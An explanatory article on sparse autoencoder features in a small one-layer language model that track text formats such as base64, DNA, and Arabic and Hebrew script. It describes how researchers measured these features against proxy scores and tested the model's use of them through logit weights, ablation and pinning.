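# Base64, code and other text-format features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

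## Base64, tokens and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary of hundreds or thousands. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, consists of a direction and a rule for when the feature is on and how strongly.

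Some features activate on a single word and others on a topic. A format feature stays active through most of a passage in one recognisable kind of text, such as base64, source code, Arabic script or a run of DNA letters. Format features are unusually easy to check, because a short program can test whether a string could be base64 without anyone having to judge what it means.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented example, a base64 feature found in a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic. The smallest dictionary for that model has one base64 feature, but larger dictionaries have several narrower ones, an effect that researchers call feature splitting. The model may treat these narrower kinds of base64 differently, or the divisions may come from the SAE's training and match nothing in the model. Deciding between these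 explanations takes some knowledge of base64, of how text reaches a model, and of what an SAE computes.

### Base64

A lot of older software, especially email, carries only plain text. Base64 gets around this by writing any data, such as an image or a cryptographic key, in 64 printable characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines the standard version. Its alphabet gives the capital letters A to Z the values 0 to 25, the lowercase letters 26 to 51, the digits 52 to 61, the plus sign 62 and the slash 63. Each character represents six bits, which have exactly 64 possible values, so three bytes (24 bits) become four characters.

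The word "Cat" is three bytes long, so it fills one round of the procedure.

| Step | Result for "Cat" |
|---|---|
| Byte values of the letters | 67, 97, 116 |
| The same in binary, eight bits each | 01000011 01100001 01110100 |
| The same 24 bits, regrouped in sixes | 010000 110110 000101 110100 |
| Value of each group | 16, 54, 5, 52 |
| Character with that value | Q, 2, F, 0 |

In base64, "Cat" becomes "Q2F0". A space is byte 32, or 00100000. Three spaces regroup as 001000 000010 000000 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which are written as "ICAg". Six spaces give "ICAgICAg", so encoding a file with a lot of indentation produces that string repeatedly.

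When the data run out partway through a group of three bytes, the encoder fills the rest of the last six-bit group with zeros and marks the shortfall with one equals sign if two bytes were left over, or two if only one was. Because of this grouping, the same word can look completely different depending on where it falls. "Cat" is encoded as "Q2F0", but with a space in front it becomes "IENhdA==".

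Base64 text still does not look random in every respect. Ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation belong to the ASCII character set, and every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit. When such text is encoded, the first character in each group of four must therefore come from the first half of the Base64 alphabet, A to Z or a to f. When an encrypted file is encoded, that character can be any of the 64. Josefsson warns more generally that the encoding hides a password from view but does not keep it secret, and that the output has a characteristic probability distribution. A language model could use these patterns to predict the text.

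### How a tokenizer cuts up each format

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model receives these tokens rather than characters. The model then predicts the next token from those before it. The usual tokenization method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common English words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

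Base64 has few recurring strings for a tokenizer to learn, so it mostly splits into short tokens such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". Some strings recur often enough to become single tokens, such as "ICAgICAg" in the vocabulary that Bricken and colleagues used. The tokenizer keeps adjacent digits together, so it splits "Bq89mp" into [Bq][89][mp], never [Bq][8][9][mp].

A tokenizer splits DNA sequences into short runs of nucleotide letters such as "AGT" and "GCC", some of which also appear in other text ("CAT" is the usual example). Source code shares most of its tokens with other text. A variable name like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE splits into capitalised pieces with underscores between them, and "return" is both a keyword in many programming languages and an English verb. Base64 overlaps with other text even more, because any short run of letters might appear in it. For example, the token "fr" can be part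 of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French.

Arabic and Hebrew pose a different problem, because a single character can become more than one token. Computers commonly store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an ASCII character and two or more for most others. If a character was too rare in the tokenizer's sample to get its own token, the tokenizer splits its bytes across tokens. The Arabic letter ث is stored as the bytes D8 and AB in hexadecimal, and Bricken and colleagues report that it reaches their model as two tokens, one per byte. The first byte roughly indicates the script, since D8 and D9 begin many Arabic letters and D7 begins most characters in the basic Hebrew block. The second byte identifies the letter. Tamil characters take three bytes, of which the first two usually form one token and the third another.

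Some patterns in a model's input come from the tokenizer rather than from the language or file type. These tokenizer effects are real patterns, and a model can lower its error by using them. They differ from dictionary artifacts, which are patterns that the SAE's training objective produces and that the model itself lacks.

### Neurons and superposition

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then works on each position separately. The MLP block multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the model most relevant here, the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers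 with zero. The function's outputs are the MLP activations, and each place in that list of outputs is a neuron. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

An obvious way to study a language model is to collect the texts that strongly activate each neuron and look for a common theme. Often the texts have several unrelated themes. One neuron in the model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and it is hard to tell what the network is doing when one of them is active.

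The leading explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes it as a network representing more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. To represent thousands of properties, the network must use overlapping directions, so reading off one property picks up some interference from others. Superposition is worthwhile when the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two overlapping properties then seldom occur together.

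Suppose a network uses a single number to record the strength of two properties, with positive values for "this is base64" and negative values for "this is Korean". Hardly any text is both, so ReLU of the number recovers the base64 signal and ReLU of its negative recovers the Korean one. Shi and colleagues analyse the general case of two properties in one dimension. They find that as the properties get rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while no purely linear decoder explains more than half of the variance in each.

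Polysemantic neurons are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could represent properties along orthogonal directions that aren't aligned with its neurons. Every neuron would then respond to a mixture of properties, even without crowding.

Bricken and colleagues give a second reason neurons respond to unrelated things. Their example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron comes on for only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it comes on for two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The Anthropic team had also tried to train models with very sparse activations, down to a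 single active neuron at a time, and found that the neurons still mixed unrelated things. They gave up on building a model without mixed neurons and began decomposing an ordinary one.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let x be the list of MLP activations at one token. The SAE works in two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix, b and c are lists of constants, and f has one number for each feature in the dictionary. This number is the feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is off. The second line is the decoder, which computes x̂, an approximation to the original x. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's activation, sums the results, and adds back b.

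Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over a great many samples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of all the feature activations. Because any activation adds to the penalty, training pushes features that contribute little to the reconstruction toward zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. The columns of D are all fixed at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long.

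When the dictionary has more features than x has numbers, many different combinations of features can reproduce the same x. Sparsity narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods for this problem but chose the SAE, partly because it scales to billions of samples and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find structure in the activations that the model itself can't use. An SAE is built much like an MLP block, so it should be about as powerful as one.

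The autoencoder's training loss does not refer to base64 or any other format, or to the model's predictions, so if a feature has a sensible effect on the next token, that is independent evidence in its favour. But the loss's sparsity penalty is a reason for caution, because it rewards descriptions that use few features at a time whether or not the model is organised that way.

Dictionary size is the number of features, or columns in D, and the researcher chooses it before training. A larger dictionary can include features for rarer and more specific things, but it can also split a broad feature into several narrower ones, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

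### The one-layer model and its dictionaries

Anthropic published the study by Bricken and colleagues in October 2023. The study's language model was very small even for that year, with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP block. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and chat logs. To get training data for the SAEs, they ran 40 million passages through the model, took the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each, and used about 8 billion of the resulting samples.

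The team trained this model twice with the same data and settings but different random seeds, so the two copies, called A and B, started from different weights. Most of the work concerns A, and B serves as a comparison. The team trained SAEs of several sizes on each copy. A name such as A/1 identifies a model and a training run, and A/1/2357 is feature 2357 in that run.

| Run | Features in the dictionary | Features per neuron |
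|---|---|---|
| A/0 | 512 | 1 |
| A/1 | 4,096 | 8 |
| A/2 | 16,384 | 32 |
| A/5 | 131,072 | 256 |

The study examines run A/1 most closely, and B/1 is its counterpart on the second model. Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 never activated in a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million.

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the model the dictionaries capture by replacing the real activations with the SAE's approximation. With A/1, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides, and with A/5 it kept 94.5%. They warn against relying on these percentages because the remaining loss may hide a long tail of rare features.

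Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose such a small model. It probably has fewer features to find, so a modest dictionary might cover them. More importantly, its only MLP block feeds almost directly into the logits, so a researcher can calculate from the weights which tokens a feature makes more or less likely. In a deeper model, later layers transform a feature's effect before it reaches the output, which makes the calculation less straightforward. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that results from a one-layer model may not carry over to deeper ones.

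### Formats, tokens, and tokens inside formats

A feature can be active on base64 text without being a base64 feature in the sense that matters here. At least three kinds of feature can be active in the middle of a base64 string, and the ambiguous token "fr" shows how they differ.

A format feature for base64 would be active on the token "fr" inside an encoded string and on most of the surrounding tokens, whatever they were, but not on "fr" in a dictionary entry. Such features belong to a wider class, context features, which also includes features for a language or a subject.

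A single-token feature for "fr" would activate on every "fr" token and on no other token. The small dictionaries contain surprisingly many single-token features, such as one for words that begin with a separate token "P". These features are unexpected in an MLP block because a model can learn what usually follows a given token without using that block.

A token-in-context feature responds to a particular token in a particular context. A feature for "fr" in base64 would activate on that token there, but not on neighbouring tokens or on "fr" in other text. Actual examples from A/0 include a feature for "the" in mathematical writing (A/0/341) and one for the opening angle bracket in HTML (A/0/20). Bricken and colleagues hadn't expected so many of these features. In a larger run, A/4, they counted more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the", each in a different setting.

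The boundaries between these categories are less clear in practice. A feature that activates on all the letters in base64 but not the digits could be classified as a format feature with gaps, or as a token-in-context feature if "token" is defined very broadly. Looking at a dozen of its strongest examples would not show which description fits better, since they might all be strings of letters.

### Earlier sightings in single neurons

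Researchers found neurons for text formats before anyone found features for them. In *Softmax Linear Units*, an earlier Anthropic study, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the model to make its neurons easier to interpret, an approach the company's researchers later dropped. They introduced an activation function, SoLU, that multiplies each number in a list of activations by its softmax value over that list. Large values then suppress small ones (4, 1, 4, 1 becomes roughly 2, 0, 2, 0), which discourages the network from spreading a property over many neurons.

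In a one-layer model of this type, they found a neuron that appeared to fire specifically on base64. As one would hope for such a neuron, its weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. They also found a neuron for text in capitals, and they describe a hexadecimal neuron that was replaced in larger models by separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Bricken and colleagues later found a feature for each of the three formats in A/0.

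The figures in the SoLU study are for neurons in general, not these three specifically. Elhage and colleagues took models of five sizes and drew 60 neurons from an ordinary version and 60 from a SoLU version of each. For each neuron, they showed a rater about 20 text snippets in which it fired strongly. The rater had a minute or two to decide whether one rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters were study authors, but they did not know which version a neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary versions and about 60% in the SoLU versions. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the gap was smaller, at 33% and 42%.

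Elhage and colleagues have since lost confidence in the measure, because their raters saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron can look consistent in those examples and still respond more weakly to many other things. The same doubt applies to the base64 neuron. The agreement between its examples and its output weights is some evidence that it detects base64, but they call this part of their work informal exploration and did not measure how often the neuron fired outside base64 or failed to fire within it.

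In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set out to find neurons of this kind in seven ordinary models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use only a small number of neurons, k. When k is one, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the property. The team labelled passages by natural language, programming language and source within the Pile, averaged each neuron's activations over a passage, and tested the probes on held-out passages.

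The search found neurons called context neurons, including ones for French, Go code and US patents. Activations were then recorded token by token to rule out, for example, that the French neuron responded only to French nouns. In the billion-parameter model, one neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but inactive on the same word in other programming languages.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the models depended on these neurons by setting one neuron to zero and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose. On French passages, loss rose by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Loss on other kinds of text barely rose. This difference between models makes it risky to judge a neuron's importance from one size of model. The results don't show whether the larger model spreads the work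 over more neurons or has more ways to compensate when one is disabled.

Even these neurons do not match their categories exactly. Many of the code neurons stop activating inside comments, and the French neuron activates on French names in text that is otherwise not French. The team thought each neuron probably did respond to one thing, but said they could not prove it, because the sample could always have missed a very rare second trigger. Probes also require somebody to think of the property and label the text before the search can start. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find formats that nobody thought to look for, but it produces thousands of numbered features with no indication of what any of them tracks.

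## Measuring whether a feature tracks a format

Finding a candidate feature for a particular format is fairly easy, even in a dictionary with thousands of features. A researcher can run text in that format through the model and note which feature is most active. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied the most active feature in run A/1 for each of four formats: Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew script.

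Another way is to search the labels that language models have written for features. Neuronpedia, a website that displays features from openly available models, lists a GPT-2 Small feature labeled "words related to the Arabic language" and a Llama 3.1 8B feature labeled "various forms of the Arabic script". Only the Llama label describes a format. A feature for words about Arabic might activate on an English sentence about Arabic grammar but stay inactive throughout a page of an Egyptian newspaper. Both labels are guesses that a language model made from a sample of text, so they still need testing.

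It also helps to decide what counts as the format. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives the characters at the end of a YouTube link as an example of base64. Those characters identify a video rather than encode a message, so "base64" here means text that looks like base64, whether or not it decodes to anything readable.

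For each candidate feature, Bricken and colleagues compute a score called a proxy from the text alone. They compare the proxy with the feature's activations, from zero to the maximum, and then read examples where the two don't match.

### Building the proxy

The proxy is the logarithm of a ratio:

score(s) = log [ P(s | format) / P(s) ]

Here s is a string of one or more tokens, P(s | format) is its probability in text of the given format, and P(s) is its probability in the training text as a whole. A positive score means the string is more probable in the format than in text generally. Bricken and colleagues chose logarithms because a feature's effect on the logits is roughly linear and logits are on a logarithmic scale, so they expected useful features to track log-likelihoods.

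The estimate of P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in s, regardless of their order. The other term depends on the format. For base64, each of the 64 characters has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰. For DNA, the letters A, T, C and G each have probability 1/4.

A feature's activation at one token can depend on the tokens before it, so the proxy scores strings of different lengths that end at the current token and keeps the highest score.

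Suppose a file contains "key=zfmFfr", and the tokenizer splits the end of it into [=][zf][mF][fr]. The frequencies in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Invented frequency in all text | Probability in base64 | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 1 in 200 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −17.7 |
| zf | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/4,096 | 5.5 |
| mF | 1 in 500,000 | 1/4,096 | 4.8 |
| fr | 1 in 2,000 | 1/4,096 | −0.7 |

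Since the probabilities multiply, the logarithms add. Four strings end at "fr" without reaching back into "key":

- "fr" scores −0.7
- "mFfr" scores 4.1
- "zfmFfr" scores 9.6
- "=zfmFfr" scores −8.1

The proxy for that token is therefore 9.6. Although "fr" is more common in ordinary text than in random base64, the two rare fragments before it easily outweigh this. Longer words score badly even though all their letters belong to the base64 alphabet. Random base64 would produce the six letters of "return" at a given position about once in 69 billion tries, far less often than the word appears in ordinary text.

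Bricken and colleagues apply the DNA proxy only to groups of at least two tokens, because a token such as "CAT" would always look like DNA by itself. Its probability in DNA is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, which is much higher than its probability in ordinary text.

For Arabic and Hebrew they use Bayes' rule, which gives

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

Dividing by P(s) leaves P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). A program can estimate the numerator from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and groups most scripts into blocks of consecutive numbers. The estimate is 1 if all the characters in s are in Arabic blocks and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. When s is a single token that holds only part of a character, the researchers sample occurrences of the token at random and use the share that belong to Arabic text.

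Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. With P(Arabic) set to that fraction, an entirely Arabic string scores about 6.6 regardless of length, and a string with one non-Arabic character scores about −16.4. The script proxy is effectively binary, whereas the base64 proxy rises as more rare fragments occur in a row.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" to mean how often the format is present when the feature is active, which statisticians usually call precision. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the format is present. They put more effort into measuring specificity because a polysemantic feature would also be active on unrelated text and so have low specificity.

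High specificity is hard to reach for a rare format. If a feature activated on every Arabic token and on just 1% of all other tokens, only about 12% of the tokens that activate it would be Arabic, because other text is so much more common.

The actual Arabic feature, A/1/3450, does far better. Of the tokens that activate it, 81% are Arabic script, roughly 600 times the share in the training text. This figure is only 25% at the weakest activations but 98% at activations above 5.

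Bricken and colleagues combined specificity and sensitivity into one number by calculating the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy. For Arabic, they used 40 million tokens and treated the proxy as binary. The explanations in the table are theirs.

| Format | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Main explanation for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | The proxy rejects DNA with spaces or punctuation |
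| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first byte of many letters |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal |

These correlations depend on how much a feature's strength varies as well as on which tokens activate it, so they aren't percentages of agreement. Even a feature that was active on exactly the right tokens would have a correlation below 1 if its strength varied among them, because the proxy is only yes or no. If such a feature's activations on a rare format had a standard deviation equal to their mean, the correlation would be only about 0.71. So 0.74 for Arabic is a good result, though we can't tell from the correlation alone where the errors are.

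### Where the feature and the proxy disagree

The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, does not come on for all Arabic text. In one set of random examples, it was off for five instances of the prefix ال ("al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the"), and another feature, A/1/3134, was on for all five. When the tokenizer splits a letter into two bytes, A/1/3450 typically comes on only for the last token of the letter, while A/1/3399 comes on for the first. Measuring A/1/3450 alone would therefore underestimate how well the whole dictionary represents Arabic.

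Some of the mismatch comes from the proxy. Spaces, line breaks and much punctuation are outside the Arabic Unicode blocks, so the proxy marks them as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. When the feature stays active on a line break there, as a format feature should, the comparison counts it as an error.

Spaces and punctuation cause the same problem in the Hebrew comparison. A/1/416 is also weakly active on some other scripts, which does count against it. Its low sensitivity may be partly due to a complementary feature, A/1/1016, which is active on D7, the first byte of most Hebrew letters.

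The DNA feature often identifies DNA better than the proxy used to test it. The proxy accepts only the four letters, so it rejects the space in "TGG AGT" and the opening of "5'-TCT", where 5' is the usual notation for one end of a DNA strand. The feature is active in both cases, and in the second it is active from the punctuation just before the letters. Bricken and colleagues examined random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, both where the proxy accepted the text and where it didn't. In all but two of the disagreements, the feature was active on DNA that didn't fit the proxy's strict alphabet. They also found a sequence that the proxy accepted one token before the feature became active. The feature can miss the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature.

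The base64 result is the weakest of the four and the hardest to interpret. Hexadecimal strings get high base64 scores because their sixteen characters are all in the base64 alphabet and they look unlike ordinary text, but the dictionary has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817. Bricken and colleagues believe that this overly broad proxy accounts for most of the shortfall. The base64 feature also has gaps. It tends to be off for single digits inside base64, where a different feature is on, and a third feature responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text.

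A hexadecimal proxy could help test their explanation. It would give each character a probability of 1/16, four times the base64 figure. An eight-character hexadecimal string would then be 65,536 times as likely under the hexadecimal model as under the base64 model, so a program could separate most such strings from base64 by comparing the two probabilities. Bricken and colleagues mention finding hexadecimal and binary proxies useful, but they didn't use them in the published analysis. Recalculating the correlation without hexadecimal text would show how much of the gap remains.

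Explaining disagreements one at a time is risky, because someone who already believes in a feature can usually find an excuse for each one. The Arabic explanation is convincing because it names particular tokens and the features that are active on them. The base64 explanation is plausible, but so far it is mainly a judgement about the proxy. Bricken and colleagues also say they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no simple formula that could serve as a proxy.

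### Sensitivity without a proxy

Researchers have since tried to measure the sensitivity of such features, and often find large gaps. A July 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. For each topic, a newer version of Claude rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of text. The team counted a feature as detecting the topic if it was on anywhere in a snippet, which is a generous standard. Even so, the three features were off throughout most of the snippets where their topic was present. Other features filled some of the gaps, including one that tended to be on near the word "brain", but the team couldn't account for every clear instance this way.

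In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) show a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, ask it for ten more of the same kind, and count how many of the new ones activate the feature. This method needs neither a formula nor a description of the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, they tested 1,347 features with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

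Poor imitations could have produced the same result, so Tian and colleagues had people compare a sample of the failed texts with the originals, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real text that had activated the feature. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the features rather than to poor imitations.

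Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One known cause of gaps in sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases where a narrower feature activates instead.

These averages may not apply to format features. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it stayed on in at least 90% of its examples when they cut the text to ten tokens on either side of the active token. A format feature that builds up slowly over a long passage could easily fail that test.

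### Weak activations and top examples

Researchers usually inspect a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which would make the Arabic feature seem much more specific to Arabic than it is. In a random sample of twenty tokens with activations above 5, all twenty would be Arabic about two times in three. Such a sample would not reveal that three in four of the tokens with the weakest activations are not Arabic.

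Elhage and colleagues had run into this problem with neurons, so Bricken and colleagues sampled each feature's and neuron's whole activation range, which they divided into 11 equal bands from zero to the maximum. One of them then scored examples from each band without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. He gave up to 14 points, based on how confident and specific his interpretation was and how well the examples and output effects fitted it. He scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. Examples from a feature's stronger bands fitted its interpretation better than those from its weaker bands.

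There are several possible reasons why a feature is weakly active on the wrong text, and Bricken discusses three for Arabic:

- The proxy may be wrong, as with line breaks inside Arabic text.
- The language model may be unsure. If activation reflects something like confidence, a weak activation should sometimes be mistaken. A one-layer model that receives letters in separate bytes has good reason to be unsure.
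- The dictionary may be too small. If the model uses more features than the SAE has room for, the missing ones may appear as faint activity in many of the others.

Bricken and colleagues also suggest that a feature's direction may differ slightly from the one the model uses. These explanations have different consequences. For example, a bigger dictionary should help if features are missing but wouldn't remove the model's own uncertainty.

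Weak activations also matter less to the model's output, at least in a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the logits grows roughly in proportion to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by the Arabic feature's activation on it, Arabic text supplied most of the total, so the feature seems to respond mainly to Arabic. But if someone used the feature as an Arabic detector and counted any activation above zero, about a fifth of the tokens detected would not be Arabic by the proxy's standard. Raising the threshold would exclude many of these tokens but would also miss more of the Arabic.

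### Checking that the feature is not a neuron

Some neurons, such as the base64 neuron in the earlier SoLU model, already track a format fairly well, so an SAE feature might just duplicate a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues checked for this in three ways, which they describe most fully for Arabic.

*Towards Monosemanticity* searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script. Only one neuron had any, in a single example, and its other examples were eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. The Arabic script feature's direction has 512 numbers, one for each neuron. If the feature were just a single neuron, one of these numbers would be much larger than the rest. Instead, 27 had absolute values of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude were all negative.

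A direction that draws on many neurons could still behave like one of them if the others cancelled out, so for its third check, Towards Monosemanticity looked for the neuron whose activations correlated most with the feature's. The paper found this more reliable than picking the neuron with the largest value in the direction, perhaps because neurons can have very different scales of activation. The best match for the Arabic feature, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. It is also the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. Superposition would predict that languages share a neuron in this way, since a passage is seldom in several languages at once.

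DNA makes up only a tiny part of the examples that activate the neuron that best matches the DNA feature. The base64 feature has the closest match to a single neuron, A/neurons/470, but their correlation is only 0.18. That neuron responds noticeably to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and it raises the scores of other tokens, such as filename endings, more than those of base64 fragments.

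Some features may still coincide with neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication Bricken and colleagues published alongside their study, examined the feature directions in another one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of them, and two to ten neurons accounted well for another 4%. The other 92% were spread across many neurons.

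## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature could track Arabic script closely and still have no effect on what the model predicts. An SAE learns only from activations, which can reflect patterns in the text that the rest of the network doesn't use. After Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights, an SAE still found features for single words.

The one-layer model's shape allows an SAE to learn features that the model barely uses. The MLP block has 512 neurons, but its second matrix reduces their activations to 128 numbers, and the activations affect the output only through that matrix. At least 384 of the 512 dimensions of activation space therefore have no effect on the output, yet the SAE's training loss counts errors in all of them. A feature that pointed mostly along the discarded dimensions could activate on every DNA sequence in the Pile, and removing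 it would still barely change the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a feature's effects on the output in three ways. They calculated from the model's weights which tokens the feature should make more likely, removed the feature while the model processed real text, and forced it on while the model generated text.

### Logit weights

In the one-layer model, the path from a feature to the output is a short chain of multiplications:

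w = d × W × P × L × U

Here d is the feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers, and W is the MLP block's second matrix, which converts them into 128 numbers. P and L approximate layer normalisation, which the model applies to the 128 numbers before computing its predictions. P subtracts their mean, and L multiplies each by a constant, although the true rescaling depends on the input. U, the unembedding matrix, converts the result into the feature's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted each feature's weights to put the median at zero.

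A histogram of the weights for the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, has two humps. Most tokens are in a large hump around zero, and a small one far to the right contains Arabic characters and the bytes used to encode them, especially D8 and D9. The Hebrew feature has a similar second hump, and the DNA feature's top tokens are all runs of nucleotide letters.

The base64 feature also strongly raises the scores of a group of tokens, but there is no sharp gap between them and the rest. Bricken and colleagues explain this with the ambiguous token "fr", which is already fairly likely in other text, so there is less reason to raise its score.

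The proxy formula shows why the two formats should differ. Suppose the rest of the model predicted each token at its overall frequency. To correct this for base64, a feature would have to add each token's proxy score to its logit. In the worked example, those scores were 5.5 for "zf" and −0.7 for "fr". Letter strings range gradually from rare to common, so the ideal base64 weights also vary gradually. The Arabic proxy is effectively binary, so its ideal weights fall into two groups. The real weights needn't match these numbers, because attention and other features supply part of the correction.

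The weights in the large peak around zero probably mean very little. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of them to interference from overlapping directions, which slightly raises or lowers the scores of unrelated tokens. Someone who reads far enough down the list of tokens could find a spurious theme.

These features were hand-picked, so the team also ran an automated test on many more features. They gave the language model Claude an explanation it had written for a feature, showed it a new token, and asked whether the feature should make that token more likely. Half the tokens came from the feature's highest logit weights and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. Guessing would score 50%.

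Logit weights can still overstate what a feature does. They may be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature may activate only where other parts of the model have already made the tokens it promotes almost impossible. The fixed approximation to layer normalisation may also be poor. Checking for these problems requires running the model.

### Ablation

To ablate a feature, Bricken and colleagues run a passage through the model up to the MLP activations x and compute the feature's activation f at each token. They then replace x with x − f·d, where d is the feature's decoder direction, run the rest of the model, and record how the probability of each actual next token changes. They subtract the feature from the original activations, not from the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors don't affect the comparison.

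In one short passage, the Arabic feature was active at every token. Removing it made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens and better at predicting the full stop. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a feature that raises the scores of Arabic characters takes probability away from punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, including the full stop. The pattern also held in passages where the feature was about half as active, with smaller effects.

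The DNA feature is active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", but its proxy is not. Ablating the feature there makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so this early activation is useful and not a mistake.

The published results for these format features come from marked-up passages rather than averages over a whole format. They show the direction of the effect convincingly, but not how much worse the model would predict Arabic text as a whole without the feature. Gurnee and colleagues measured that kind of overall effect for their French neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe an estimate that takes less compute and could cover more text, in which the feature's activation at each token is multiplied by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. This estimate ignores the denominators in the softmax and layer normalisation, so it has some of the problems that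 ablation avoids.

Ablating one feature may have little effect even if the model uses the format heavily. In A/1, several features respond to Arabic script, and ablating one leaves the others in place. The more features a dictionary splits a format into, the smaller the effect of ablating any one of them is likely to be.

### Pinning

The third test turns the feature on where it would normally be off. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation even for a weak model. They then fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation and sampled text. They report that text sampled with features fixed this way matches the features' interpretations.

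Pinning a feature shows that it is enough to change the model's output, while ablating it shows whether it affects the output on ordinary text. A feature could pass the pinning test and be nearly irrelevant to ordinary text, because the test sets its activation far higher than usual in a context where it would never be active. In a one-layer model, pinning also mostly repeats the evidence from logit weights, because a large enough multiple of any direction that favours Arabic characters will produce Arabic characters.

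### Loops through generated text

Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, so a feature can affect which features are on at the next step. In the simplest case, a feature keeps itself on. The smallest dictionary, A/0, has a single base64 feature, which raises the scores of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". When the model writes one of them, the text looks more like base64, so the feature stays on.

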